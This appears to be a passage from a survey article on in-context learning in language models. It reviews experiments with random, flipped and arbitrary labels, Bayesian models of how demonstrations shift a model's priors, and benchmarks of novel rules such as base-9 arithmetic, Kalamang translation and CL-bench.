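Results from newer models mostly support the critics. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, repeated the test on the 16 original classification datasets with seven more recent models of about a billion weights, including Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. Accuracy varied strongly with the share of correct labels. When at most a quarter of the labels were correct, adding demonstrations made the models perform worse. These models are smaller than GPT-J, so size alone can't explain why labels mattered more.

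Wrong labels still do little harm on some tasks, though. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) shuffled the labels in demonstrations for two models that process audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal. Both followed the requested output format as well as before and recognised emotions in speech about as well, but transcribed speech noticeably less accurately.

Wrong labels also harm current commercial systems. Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, tested models that return a probability for each option in a list, using demonstrations chosen for their similarity to the text being classified. When 30% of the available examples had the label of an easily confused category, accuracy fell by 7.0 points on the main model, Jev 1.13, and by an average of 12.6 points on six others. In a separate test on Jev, accuracy was 13.1 points higher when correct demonstrations were deleted than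 when they were given wrong labels. A wrong label therefore pushes the model towards another answer, in addition to removing the right one.

Some of this may be the model simply copying the label of a similar text, which uses the pairing of texts and labels but doesn't require working out a general rule. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) also found in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* that relabelling a fixed set of similar texts redirected the predictions of Mistral and Llama models. But on the two tasks where such demonstrations helped substantially, a vote among the labels of the most similar texts, without a language model, recovered 74% to 93% of the improvement.

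### Right and wrong labels cancel

Even if random labels had no effect on accuracy at all, it would not follow that the model had ignored them. In the earlier example with normal and flipped labelling, each right label multiplies the odds in favour of the normal task by nine, and each wrong one divides them by nine. After r right labels and w wrong ones,

odds after the demonstrations = odds before × 9^(r − w)

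With eight right labels and eight wrong ones, the factor is 9⁰ = 1, so a Bayesian learner that uses all 16 pairings ends up with a posterior equal to its prior. If that prior strongly favours normal labelling, the learner will label the next film review correctly, just as a model that ignored the pairings would.

Random labels do not always split evenly between right and wrong, so the learner needs a strong prior against the flipped task. If that task has a prior of 0.001, the learner switches to it when at least ten of 16 labels are wrong, as they are in about 23% of random prompts. With a prior of one in a million, it takes at least twelve wrong labels, which occur in about 4% of prompts. Labels that are all wrong are a sharper test than random ones because there are no correct labels to offset them. On a two-label task they are the same as flipped labels, and GPT-J's loss of nearly 10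 points in classification suggests that the pairing of inputs with labels had some influence.

Bodner fitted a model of this general form to Jev's answers, adding each option's prior to a weighted count of the demonstrations that carried its label. The model correctly predicted that wrong labels do more damage when they are all the same than when they differ. But it predicted an extra loss of 6.7 points, and the actual extra loss was 13.2, so repeated labels influenced Jev more than a simple sum would predict.

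A more sophisticated learner would also consider a third possibility, that the labels are pure noise. Eight correct and eight incorrect labels are about 3,500 times as likely under pure noise as under normal labelling with one mistake in ten. If the learner starts with a 99% probability on normal labelling and 1% on noise, ignoring the flipped task, these 16 labels reduce its probability of "positive" for a favourable review from about 90% to 51%. It still answers "positive", so its accuracy doesn't change even though it has lost nearly all its confidence.

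Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of the effect, so Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) measured probabilities instead. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, they repeated the random-label test on the LLaMa, LLaMa-2 and Falcon models. Wherever correct demonstrations had helped a model beat guessing, random labels almost always lowered the probability it gave to the right answer. This happened on all nine tasks for the largest model, LLaMa-2 70B. On film reviews, its average log likelihood fell by 0.51, so the typical probability of the right label fell by about 40%. The Falcon models also became less certain on that task, but only one of them lost much accuracy. Kossen and colleagues say the original study also found little effect because it mostly used 16 demonstrations, when the effect grows with more, and because only one of its models had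 over 20 billion weights.

Experiments with random labels can show that a model doesn't learn its mapping from the demonstrations alone, because a classifier trained from scratch on the same pairs would perform at chance. If experimenters measure probabilities, they can also show that the pairings have some influence. But these experiments can't distinguish a model that chooses between stored tasks from one that can learn new mappings but starts with a strong prior, because both will fall back on the familiar task.

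Min and colleagues concluded that, in the strict sense of learning, language models "do not learn new tasks at test time". *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* likewise treats the random-label result as clear evidence of task retrieval. The result is good evidence that retrieval happens, but a prompt with random labels contains no new task, so failing to learn one there doesn't show whether a model can learn new tasks. A test of that ability needs labels that follow a consistent rule the model's prior does not already favour, such as flipped or arbitrary labels.

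## Can demonstrations override what a model learned in pretraining?

A model can follow flipped or arbitrary labels only if it uses the pairing of inputs with labels in the demonstrations. Arbitrary labels don't contradict anything from pretraining, so they test whether the model can learn a mapping at all. Flipped labels test whether it can learn one that contradicts its prior.

### Flipped labels and model size

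Wei and colleagues ran both tests on five families of models, using seven language tasks such as sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. Three came from OpenAI: GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion weights), InstructGPT and Codex. OpenAI had not published the sizes of the last two. The others were Google's PaLM (8, 62 and 540 billion weights) and Flan-PaLM, the same models after further training on tasks phrased as instructions. The standard prompt contained 16 demonstrations per class.

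As Wei and colleagues flipped more of the labels in the demonstrations, the accuracy of small models barely changed and often stayed above 50% even when every label was wrong. The InstructGPT model text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it was mostly giving the flipped answer. PaLM models fell as low as 31%. The largest GPT-3 model dropped only to about chance, as if the demonstrations had cancelled its prior without replacing it. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a prior emerges with scale, even though larger models presumably have stronger priors.

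Size can't fully explain whether a model follows flipped labels, because a GPT-3 model with 175 billion weights behaved like a small one. The task also matters, since even small models followed the flipped labels to some extent when classifying sentences as subjective or objective. Wei and colleagues could not say why, though a weaker prior about those labels would explain it.

Instruction tuning apparently improved the models' ability to learn mappings, but it strengthened their reliance on the usual meanings of labels even more. The smallest Flan-PaLM model beat the smallest PaLM model by 9.6 points when the labels were "foo" and "bar", but no Flan-PaLM model scored below chance when the labels were flipped.

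### New names for familiar classes

Replacing the natural labels with "foo" and "bar" greatly reduced small models' accuracy but only slightly reduced that of large ones. On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the two smaller PaLM models performed at chance, while the largest scored well above it. Arbitrary labels were almost always easier than flipped ones. For one mid-sized InstructGPT model, accuracy on film reviews was 74 points higher with arbitrary labels than with flipped ones, so the model could use the pairings of inputs and labels and failed only when they contradicted its prior.

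A model that passes this test has still learned rather little, only new names for two classes that it could already tell apart. Wei and colleagues therefore added a task with no familiar classes. Each input was a list of N whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, and its label depended on whether

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_N x_N > t

for coefficients and a threshold that the prompt did not reveal. At N = 16, the largest Codex model beat guessing by 19 points, and it could still do the task at N = 64. The smaller Codex models were close to guessing at 16. But all three PaLM models managed N = 8, the longest lists that Wei and colleagues gave them, with little difference between sizes. Neither family beat a support vector machine, a standard classification algorithm.

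Pan and colleagues measured task recognition by a model's accuracy with random labels, and task learning by its accuracy with arbitrary labels. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models, with 350 million to 175 billion weights, on 16 classification datasets.

Even the smallest GPT-3 model showed some recognition of the task, scoring about 10 points above chance with eight randomly labelled demonstrations. Using larger models or more demonstrations improved this score little. Accuracy with arbitrary labels rose with model size and, except in small models, with the number of demonstrations. With 32 demonstrations, the largest models did far better with arbitrary labels than with random ones. The rise was steeper for sentiment than for judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the models seemed to rely more on what they already knew.

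The two studies disagree about the largest GPT-3 model. Pan and colleagues found that with 16 demonstrations, the model was as accurate with arbitrary labels as with correct ones. In tests by Wei and colleagues, it had some of the largest drops in accuracy when they switched the labels to "foo" and "bar". The studies used different datasets and prompt formats, so whether a model appears able to learn a mapping probably depends on such details more than either paper's summary suggests.

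*Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) measured task recognition and task learning over the course of pretraining and found that the two abilities compete. The stronger the competition, the worse the models were at in-context learning overall.

### Who wrote this message?

Kossen and colleagues wanted a task that could not have appeared in any training text, so two of them used their own private messages. Each demonstration paired a message with its author, and the model had to identify which of the two had written a new message. Every LLaMa, LLaMa-2 and Falcon model they tested beat guessing except the small instruction-tuned Falcon. LLaMa-2's accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations and with model size.

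This is better evidence of task learning than success with "foo" and "bar", since no model could have stored the difference between these two people's styles. The models could still draw on familiar features such as punctuation and vocabulary, but they had to learn which features separated the two writers. The result therefore falls somewhere between recognition and learning.

Kossen and colleagues also found a way to track in-context learning that takes little compute. A language model computes a prediction for every token in its prompt, so one pass over a prompt with n demonstrations gives its prediction for the first label after no demonstrations, for the second after one, and so on. This let them plot results at every context size up to the model's limit. They recorded accuracy, the log likelihood of the right label, and entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability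 over the possible labels. With ordinary labels, accuracy levelled off quickly while the probabilities kept improving.

### A preference that persists

When Kossen and colleagues flipped the labels in the demonstrations, the models partly learned the new rule, scoring well above chance against the flipped labels. But they remained much less certain than with normal labels, and adding more demonstrations eventually stopped narrowing this gap. The gap was not reliably smaller in larger models. On film reviews, the difference in entropy was 0.52 for LLaMa-2 7B and 0.17 for the 70B model, but on news topics it rose from 0.75 to 1.00. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped at first but made no difference after enough demonstrations.

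Models learned the arbitrary labels A and B equally fast whichever way they were assigned. They learned them more slowly than normal labels but faster than flipped ones, as one would expect if the prior from pretraining makes flipped labels harder to learn.

Kossen and colleagues concluded that label preferences from pretraining have a permanent effect. They said their results contradict the claim that large models can override these preferences while small ones ignore flipped labels. Part of the dispute is about what counts as overriding. Wei and colleagues looked for accuracy below 50%, which a model can easily reach without meeting Kossen and colleagues' standard of eventually following flipped labels as confidently as normal ones.

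Another experiment changed the rule partway through the prompt. Some prompts gave N normal demonstrations followed by N flipped ones, some reversed the order, and some alternated. All three contain equal numbers of each kind, so a learner that gave every demonstration the same weight would make the same predictions on all three. The models' predictions instead tended to follow whichever rule came last.

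### Hundreds of demonstrations

The prompts in these experiments had filled the models' context windows, so performance that appeared to level off might have kept rising slowly with more demonstrations. Agarwal and colleagues (2024) tested much longer prompts in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*. One task used sentences from financial news, with the meanings of the labels positive, neutral and negative swapped. They found that hundreds of demonstrations could overcome biases from pretraining, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent effect.

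It is less clear how far this result extends. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) cites the study as showing that many demonstrations can overcome biases, but *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) cites it as showing that smaller models struggle to reverse the meanings of labels even with hundreds of demonstrations. Both descriptions can be right if the number of demonstrations needed depends on the model.

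Other studies, using tasks without flipped labels, also found that longer prompts keep helping. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) repeated another of the many-shot tasks, in which Gemini 1.5 Pro reads a string of 20 binary digits and reports the running parity, "even" or "odd", at each digit. Accuracy again rose with the number of demonstrations. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) found that, on datasets with many possible labels, accuracy kept improving into the thousands of demonstrations. It also found that the gains did not come from encoding many demonstrations together. A longer prompt may therefore help partly because it is more likely to contain a demonstration similar to the new input, and using that demonstration requires less than inferring a rule from the whole set.

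### Failure to learn, or a strong prior?

Bayesian inference predicts that demonstrations will override a strong prior slowly. In the film-review example, a lower prior on the flipped task only increased the number of demonstrations the learner needed to switch.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a model of this kind to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They mostly used tasks where the model starts out strongly inclined towards the opposite answer. Its behaviour followed an S-shaped curve, changing little at first, then switching quickly, then levelling off. The fit has the form

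log odds of the new rule = log prior odds + c × N^(1−α)

where N is the number of demonstrations. If α is zero, every demonstration counts equally, and if it is above zero, each one adds less than the one before. The correlation between the predicted and actual probabilities on held-out data was 0.98.

Diminishing returns matter a lot when the prior is low. The table applies this formula to the film-review example, with c = log 9 so that the first demonstration still multiplies the odds by nine. The value α = 0.5 is illustrative.

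| Prior on the flipped task | Demonstrations needed to pass 50%, α = 0 | With α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 4 | 10 |
| One in a million | 7 | 40 |
| One in a trillion | 13 | 159 |

A model that needs more than a hundred flipped demonstrations may thus be learning from every one of them. But the formula implies that confidence in the new rule keeps rising with more demonstrations, so it doesn't explain why the models' uncertainty stopped falling.

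The preference for recent demonstrations may be part of the answer. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed models 50 flips of a coin that landed heads 75% of the time, followed by 50 flips of one that landed heads 25% of the time. Ordinary Bayesian updating did not match the models' predictions. The match was much closer, and in some cases almost perfect, when each new flip multiplied the weight of all earlier flips by a factor γ. The best-fitting γ was 0.88 for the base Llama 3.1 8B model and 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version. This discount limits the total weight of past flips to 1/(1 − γ), equivalent to about eight flips for the base model and two for the tuned one.

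If a model discounts labelled demonstrations like this but keeps its pretrained preference at full strength, the evidence against that preference soon reaches a limit. Some doubt about the flipped rule would then remain no matter how long the prompt is, as Kossen and colleagues observed. This explanation is a conjecture because a model may not treat labels like coin flips, and a limit as low as eight demonstrations would be hard to reconcile with the gains from hundreds.

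A text predictor may also be right to discount old evidence, because documents change speaker and subject, and the latest lines are often the best guide to the next one. Discounting would be a mistake if the data were known to be a fixed set in arbitrary order.

Gupta and colleagues attribute most departures from Bayesian behaviour to poor priors rather than to faulty updating. Every model started out biased towards heads. Stating the coin's bias in words hardly changed base models' predictions, but showing them actual flips did. *BayesBench* (2026) gives a less favourable picture of updating. Given up to 100 flips, one per turn, models generally moved in the right direction, but small ones often stayed too close to 50%. Larger ones often became far more certain than the flips justified, and a poor prior does not easily explain such overconfidence after dozens of flips.

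### Newer small models

Models with about a billion weights can now follow flipped labels on some tasks. Wang, Tse and Zhu found that every model they tested on one group of tasks could do so, including two with 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights that had gained little or nothing from ordinary demonstrations. Flipped labels leave more room for improvement because a model cannot guess the reversed rule without demonstrations, but the result still contradicts the earlier view that small models ignore such labels.

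Krishna Kumar reaches the opposite conclusion for eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights, arguing that they cannot flip their labels at all. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. But this measure counts predictions that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible when the two differ, so any model would score zero. The accuracy figures are more informative. One flipped demonstration lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by only 5 to 10 points on sentiment tasks. On a set of film reviews, its accuracy fell from 90.4% with no demonstrations to 47.4% with eight flipped ones, which means it gave the flipped answer slightly more than half the time. The model was still moving towards the new rule when the experiment stopped, even though the prompt told it to classify the reviews in the normal way.

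Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, provide the clearest recent evidence on size. They gave four Qwen3 base models prompts with twelve demonstrations, on tasks such as telling sentences about animals from sentences about food. They ran each prompt once with its natural labels and once with the two labels swapped. They measured the margin, defined as the natural logarithm of the probability of the label that fits the demonstrations divided by the probability of the other label. If R is the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations and P is the part that follows the words' usual meaning, the margin is R + P with natural labels and R − P with swapped ones.

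| Weights | Demonstrations (R) | Word meaning (P) | Margin with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | +0.14 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | +0.35 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | +1.05 |

Larger models do have stronger priors, as Wei and colleagues supposed, but the influence of the demonstrations grows faster with size. Even the smallest model is influenced by the flipped labels, but its prior almost cancels their effect, so it would appear to be guessing if one measured only accuracy. The 8-billion-weight model's margin of 1.05 corresponds to odds of nearly three to one in favour of the flipped label, so the model usually follows the demonstrations, but without much confidence.

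In the 4-billion-weight model, post-training made both influences about two and a half times stronger and left their ratio almost unchanged. This seems to differ from what instruction tuning did in Flan-PaLM, so the effect on flipped labels may depend on the kind of post-training.

Small models can also abandon familiar labels very quickly when they don't have to learn a mapping. Liu labelled all eight demonstrations in a cat-or-dog task "cat" and then tested descriptions of dogs. Six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion weights got at most 12% right, compared with 51% to 86% with balanced labels. When the labels were a mixture of five nonsense words, four models gave "dog" a probability below 0.2%. Eight labels in a row that are neither "cat" nor "dog" are good evidence that the ninth won't be either. Liu, however, considers the result inconsistent with Bayesian accounts, on the grounds that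 varied nonsense should be uninformative.

Asking a model to put the rule into words does not necessarily make it rely less on its prior. In *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning* (2024), models wrote rules for classifying texts, and flipping the labels in the demonstrations hardly changed the rules' accuracy in one of two prompt formats. In both formats, the rules models wrote with demonstrations were no better than those they wrote without any.

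There is much less evidence on frontier models. The flipped-label experiments from 2025 and 2026 described here used open models with at most 12 billion weights. Closed models are also harder to test this way because, as Gupta and colleagues point out, developers don't expose the internal probabilities of systems such as GPT-4 and Claude, and accuracy alone can miss much of the effect. The Qwen3 results suggest that much larger models should follow flipped labels readily, but that extrapolates from four sizes of one model family.

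## Can language models learn rules they have never met?

A rule new to a language model would test learning more directly than flipped or arbitrary labels do. But it is hard to prove that a rule is new, because most developers don't publish their training data. Wu, Qiu and colleagues concede in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) that researchers can never be certain how rare something was in pretraining.

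There is also no clear point at which a rule becomes new, because a rule may combine familiar steps, as "double, then add one" does. Researchers therefore make one part of a task new and accept that other parts may be familiar.

| Method | What is probably new | What may be familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Replace words or digits with invented symbols | The look of the inputs | The rule |
| Generate data from random numbers | The particular function and its outputs | The family of functions |
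| Change one condition of a well-known task | The combination | Each part, and sometimes the variant |
| Use a language with almost no text online | The words | Grammar shared with other languages |
| Have experts invent laws, games or manuals | The facts and rules | The genre and the reasoning required |

Researchers can also use private data, as in the author-identification test, or hand-made puzzles such as the coloured grids of ARC. Any test becomes less novel once it is public, because later models may train on it.

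### Known procedures in unfamiliar form

Wu and colleagues changed one condition in each of 11 tasks that language models handled well. For example, they tested addition in base 9 instead of base 10, where 27 + 35 is 63 rather than 62 because digits carry at nine. They also numbered the items in a Python list from one instead of zero, and swapped the knights and bishops at the start of a chess game. The method for solving each task stays the same, so a model that has learned a general method should do about as well as before.

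"Reasoning or Reciting?" tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM 2 on familiar tasks with altered rules, such as arithmetic in base 9, mostly with instructions and no demonstrations. The tests included much easier questions to check that a model had understood the altered rule, such as which number follows a given one in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks. The models still did much worse on the altered tasks than on the original ones, though generally better than chance. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

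The models did much better on common variants than on rare ones. They added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer. GPT-4 also placed chords more accurately on a guitar with a popular alternative tuning than on one with an obscure tuning. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked demonstrations of addition narrowed the gap between base 10 and the other bases, but the gap remained large in bases 9, 11 and 16, and the gains were levelling off.

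These results fit neither pure memorisation nor a fully general method. Models that did better on the usual version of a task generally did better on the altered one too, which suggests that some of the skill carries over. Part of the gap between the two versions may exist because the altered problems are harder, since base 11 has an extra digit. But none of the variants is completely new to the models, so the gap could be larger for a rule that the training text never mentions.

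A much larger experiment on learning from demonstrations appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. In it, de Wynter takes the definition of learning from the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Let f be the learner, here a language model with its prompt, and let error(f, E) be the share of a dataset E that it labels wrongly. After seeing examples from one distribution, f has learned the task if

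Pr[error(f, E) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

for new datasets E from any distribution over the same kind of input, where ε and δ are both below one half. "Approximately" refers to the tolerated error ε, and "probably" to the tolerated chance of failure δ. De Wynter presents this as a restatement of the usual framework, but standard PAC learning tests a learner only on data from the distribution it learned from. Success under every distribution is a much stricter demand.

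The experiment covered nine formal tasks, with up to 100 demonstrations per prompt and several styles of instruction. Four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE) made 1.89 million predictions each. A program generated the data, often in arbitrary symbols, and mislabelled 5% of items by design, so a model that had learned the rule would score about 95%. The average in the table is for the best prompt on each task. On three tasks it covers fewer than four models because some runs exceeded the token limit.

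| Task | Average of models | Best model | Best conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the string contain "abcabb"? | 94% | 96% | 87% |
| Does the path visit every point of the graph once? | 89% | 93% | – |
| Is the vending machine's final balance right? | 81% | 94% | 84% |
| Is the number of zeros even? | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Do these moves join two parts of a path through a maze? | 77% | 83% | – |
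| Do these operations on a stack give this result? | 73% | 92% | 72% |
| Do these moves lead out of the maze? | 63% | 70% | – |
| Is one string the reverse of the other? | 61% | 77% | 72% |
| What is the vending machine's final balance? | 16% | 20% | – |

The conventional methods were decision trees, nearest neighbours (which copies the labels of the most similar examples) and a small neural network. One of them beat the language models' average on three of the five tasks where de Wynter ran them. But the best language model beat them on four of the five, even though they had 2,000 training examples, 20 times as many as the longest prompt contained.

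On seven of the nine tasks, average accuracy peaked at 50 or 100 demonstrations, far more than a model should need just to identify a task. But some of the improvement came from learning the required answer format. With two demonstrations and no instructions, average accuracy was between 9% and 22% on five of the yes-or-no tasks, where guessing would get about half right. The models often broke the format, and those answers were counted as wrong.

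Other variations give mixed evidence about what the models took from the demonstrations. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, accuracy started very low but came close to normal as more demonstrations were added, so the models must have been getting the task from the examples. Yet GPT-4o did at least as well on average when every demonstration had a negative label. Examples of only one class cannot show where the boundary between two classes is, so the model was probably relying on the written instructions or on what it already knew.

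Accuracy fell as the test data moved away from the distribution of the demonstrations, for instance to mazes of a different size. The decline was slight on average, but it was over three times as steep with chain-of-thought prompts, which ask for step-by-step reasoning, as with demonstrations alone. The conventional methods also got worse on shifted data, except on the task of counting zeros, so this weakness is not unique to in-context learning.

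De Wynter also stresses that closely related tasks had very different results, with a gap of 31 points between finding "abcabb" and checking a route out of a maze. The tasks are related because a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve both, but they may have little in common for a language model.

De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a real but weak form of learning that picks up regularities in the prompt and generalises poorly from them. That fairly describes the four models tested, but they all date from 2024 or earlier. De Wynter excluded reasoning models, which are post-trained to work through a problem at length before answering, because users cannot control the models' chain of thought. That training should help with tasks like checking a balance or tracing a path, which take many small steps. De Wynter expects reasoning models to do better but to remain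 inconsistent and sensitive to shifts in the data. Counting zeros and following a stack are also standard exercises in computer science, so the tasks do not test new rules, even when they use invented symbols.

### Fitting curves

Models of the same generation did better when the hidden rule was a numerical formula. In *From Words to Numbers*, Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) gave 50 input-output pairs to 12 language models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, and asked them for the output of a new input. The coefficients were random, so no model could have memorized the answers.

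In one test, the output depended linearly on one of three input variables, and the models had to find out which one. Averaged over 100 datasets, Claude 3 Opus had a mean absolute error of 0.14 and ranked third of 31 methods, behind two versions of linear regression. Ordinary linear regression, which has the right kind of formula built in, had an error of 0.12. GPT-4 had an error of 2.26, lower than two standard general-purpose methods, gradient boosting (2.58) and random forest (5.32).

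Linear functions are everywhere in textbooks, so Vacareanu and colleagues also invented some functions of their own. One is a straight line with waves added:

y = x + 10 sin(5πx/100) + 10 cos(6πx/100)

On this function, language models took eight of the top ten places, and Claude 3 Opus came first. Claude 3 Opus also beat nearest neighbours on all five non-linear functions tested, two of them invented for the study, so copying the outputs of similar inputs can't explain its performance.

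The models struggled when the outputs came from neural networks with random weights, though they generally still beat simple guesses such as the average output. A plausible reason is that no short formula describes such a function. If pretraining gives a model a prior that favours the sort of formula people write down, the model will need few points to fit a line with waves, but the prior will help little with a random network. Random forests and gradient boosting don't assume a simple formula, so they are less accurate when the data do come from one. All the conventional methods ran on default settings, so tuning might have narrowed the gap.

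Vacareanu and colleagues then measured how quickly the models improved, using cumulative regret, the total extra error compared with the best fixed strategy chosen in hindsight. If regret grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations, the average extra error does not shrink. If regret grows more slowly, for example with the square root or the logarithm, the average extra error shrinks towards zero. Slower growth gave the best fit on six of seven datasets for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, while proportional growth fitted best on six of seven for the much smaller Mistral 7B. GPT-4 also kept improving as the number of demonstrations rose from 20 to 500.

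This is strong evidence that the better models computed something from the whole set of demonstrations. It is less clear what they computed, because their explanations sometimes contradicted their predictions. The contrast with de Wynter's tasks may come partly from how sensitive the rules are to small changes in the input. A small change in x usually changes y only a little, so a rough idea of the curve is enough for a good prediction, whereas adding a single zero reverses the answer to whether the number of zeros is even.

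### A language from one book

Learning a language from a grammar book is a more natural test. Tanzer and colleagues proposed it in 2023 with the benchmark Machine Translation from One Book. It uses Kalamang, a language that linguists documented only recently and that has almost no text online. A model receives a 500-page grammar, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences, then translates new sentences to or from English. They found that models with long contexts could do this to a useful degree, and many people took the result as a sign that a model could learn a language by reading about it.

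But a grammar book contains both explanations and examples, and Tanzer and colleagues had not tested them separately. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the book's translated words and sentences, which make up less than a fifth of the text, from the rest. They gave the parts to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and scored its translations from 0 to 100 by their overlap with a reference translation.

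| In the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| No material on Kalamang | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| A word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's translated examples | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

With only the book's examples, the model translated into English as well as it did with the whole book, and into Kalamang nearly as well. When Aycock and colleagues set out the example sentences more clearly and added word-by-word glosses, the whole book's advantage in translating into Kalamang shrank to 0.7 points. The explanations alone helped, but a plain word list helped more.

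Vocabulary accounted for most of the differences. The share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt predicted the scores well, and the explanations had no significant benefit beyond the extra words they contained. The results were similar for Nepali and Guarani, which the models had probably seen a little of in training.

Grammar was slightly more useful on tasks about grammar. Aycock and colleagues asked Gemini to tell real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones, and to label the grammatical role of each part of a word. The best prompt for both tasks combined the translated examples with a systematic list of the language's features, such as its word order. But on the labelling task, which had only 97 test sentences, adding the list raised accuracy by less than a point.

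The original claim therefore holds only in a narrower form. Gemini did learn Kalamang from its context, since it could translate almost nothing without that context. But it learned mainly from paired sentences, which are ordinary demonstrations, and much of what it learned was word meanings. The experiment gives no evidence that it could apply a stated grammar rule in translation. Aycock and colleagues do not extend this finding to books in general, and they note that the grammar's author wrote it for linguists rather than learners.

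Both results come from older models. Repeating the test on newer ones is not straightforward, because the Kalamang grammar is online and they may have been trained on it. *SIEVE* (2026), a paper on training models from written material, still uses the benchmark because the internet has little else on Kalamang.

### Rules invented for the test

Experts can avoid that problem by writing new material. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had specialists prepare 500 documents and data collections containing knowledge that models were unlikely to have. Some specialists invented this knowledge, such as the legal system of a fictional country or a new programming language. Others altered real facts and definitions, or used very recent and obscure sources. Each document or collection took about 20 hours to prepare and came with several tasks, 1,899 in all. A model that attempted the tasks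 without this material solved less than 1% of them, which is good evidence that the required knowledge was new.

In February 2026, Dou and colleagues reported *CL-bench* results for ten models, all of which reasoned before answering. GPT-5.1 did best, solving 23.7% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 came second with 21.1%. The average was 17.2%. More capable models have come out since, so these figures describe the state of the art at the end of 2025. Newer models do not always score higher, however. GPT-5.2 scored 18.1%, below GPT-5.1, because it more often lost coherence in long contexts and broke stated constraints.

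The scores look very low partly because the marking is strict. Each task has 16.6 criteria on average, and an answer must meet all of them to count as correct. If a model had a 92% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it would solve only about a quarter of such tasks (0.92^16.6 ≈ 0.25). Real errors are not independent, but a model that solves 24% of the tasks could still be getting most of the details right.

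In one task, the context was the manual for an invented fleet of delivery drones, and a user asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous goods using a command that did not exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, but its alternative plan left out a required airspace request and did not specify which drone to send or where, so the response met two of the four criteria. The model had evidently taken in some of the new rules but did not apply all of them.

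Of GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55% ignored something in the context, 62% misapplied something and 35% broke a formatting instruction, and many did more than one of these. Asking GPT-5.1 to reason for longer raised its score by only 2.5 points. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tried 12 existing methods of elaborate prompting and found that they did little better than simply giving the model the whole context.

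Low scores on *CL-bench* may therefore reflect a lack of thoroughness more than an inability to learn a rule. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* traced 95.5% of the specification items for its tasks to the task or the context. Explicit statements accounted for 72% of all items and implicit examples for 2%. A model can thus find most of what it needs stated explicitly. This differs from working out an unstated rule from demonstrations, and Dou and colleagues say their tasks supply new knowledge but rely on the model's own reasoning.

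*CL-bench Life* (2026), a later benchmark from the same team, moves further in this direction. Its 405 tasks use material such as messy group chats and fragmentary records of daily life. The best of ten models solved 19.3% in April 2026. Understanding a chaotic conversation is difficult, but it seldom requires learning a new rule. *CLBench-V* (2026), which adds charts, maps and other images, is designed to test the different difficulties separately, with levels for finding evidence in the context, applying new information, and learning new knowledge.

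One of the four categories in *CL-bench* asks models to infer rules from experimental data, observations or simulated environments. The average score there was 11.8%, about six points below the other categories, and Dou and colleagues conclude that models find it harder to discover a rule than to apply a stated one. But the two strongest models each did better at finding a law behind a set of experimental measurements than in any of the three categories with stated rules. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of these measurement tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 26.9%. These tasks are the part of *CL-bench* closest to learning from demonstrations. The category's average was low because models did worse on observational data, where GPT-5.1 solved 16.8%, and in simulated environments, where most models solved less than 11%.

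## Can a transformer run a learning algorithm inside its forward pass?

Claude 3 Opus predicted the outputs of random linear functions almost as accurately as linear regression did, so its computation must have had much the same result as fitting a line. Yet a forward pass, the single run through a network's layers that turns a prompt into a prediction, changes no weights. Researchers have mostly used small transformers to study whether a forward pass can carry out a learning algorithm, because they can control all of these models' training data and inspect their computation.

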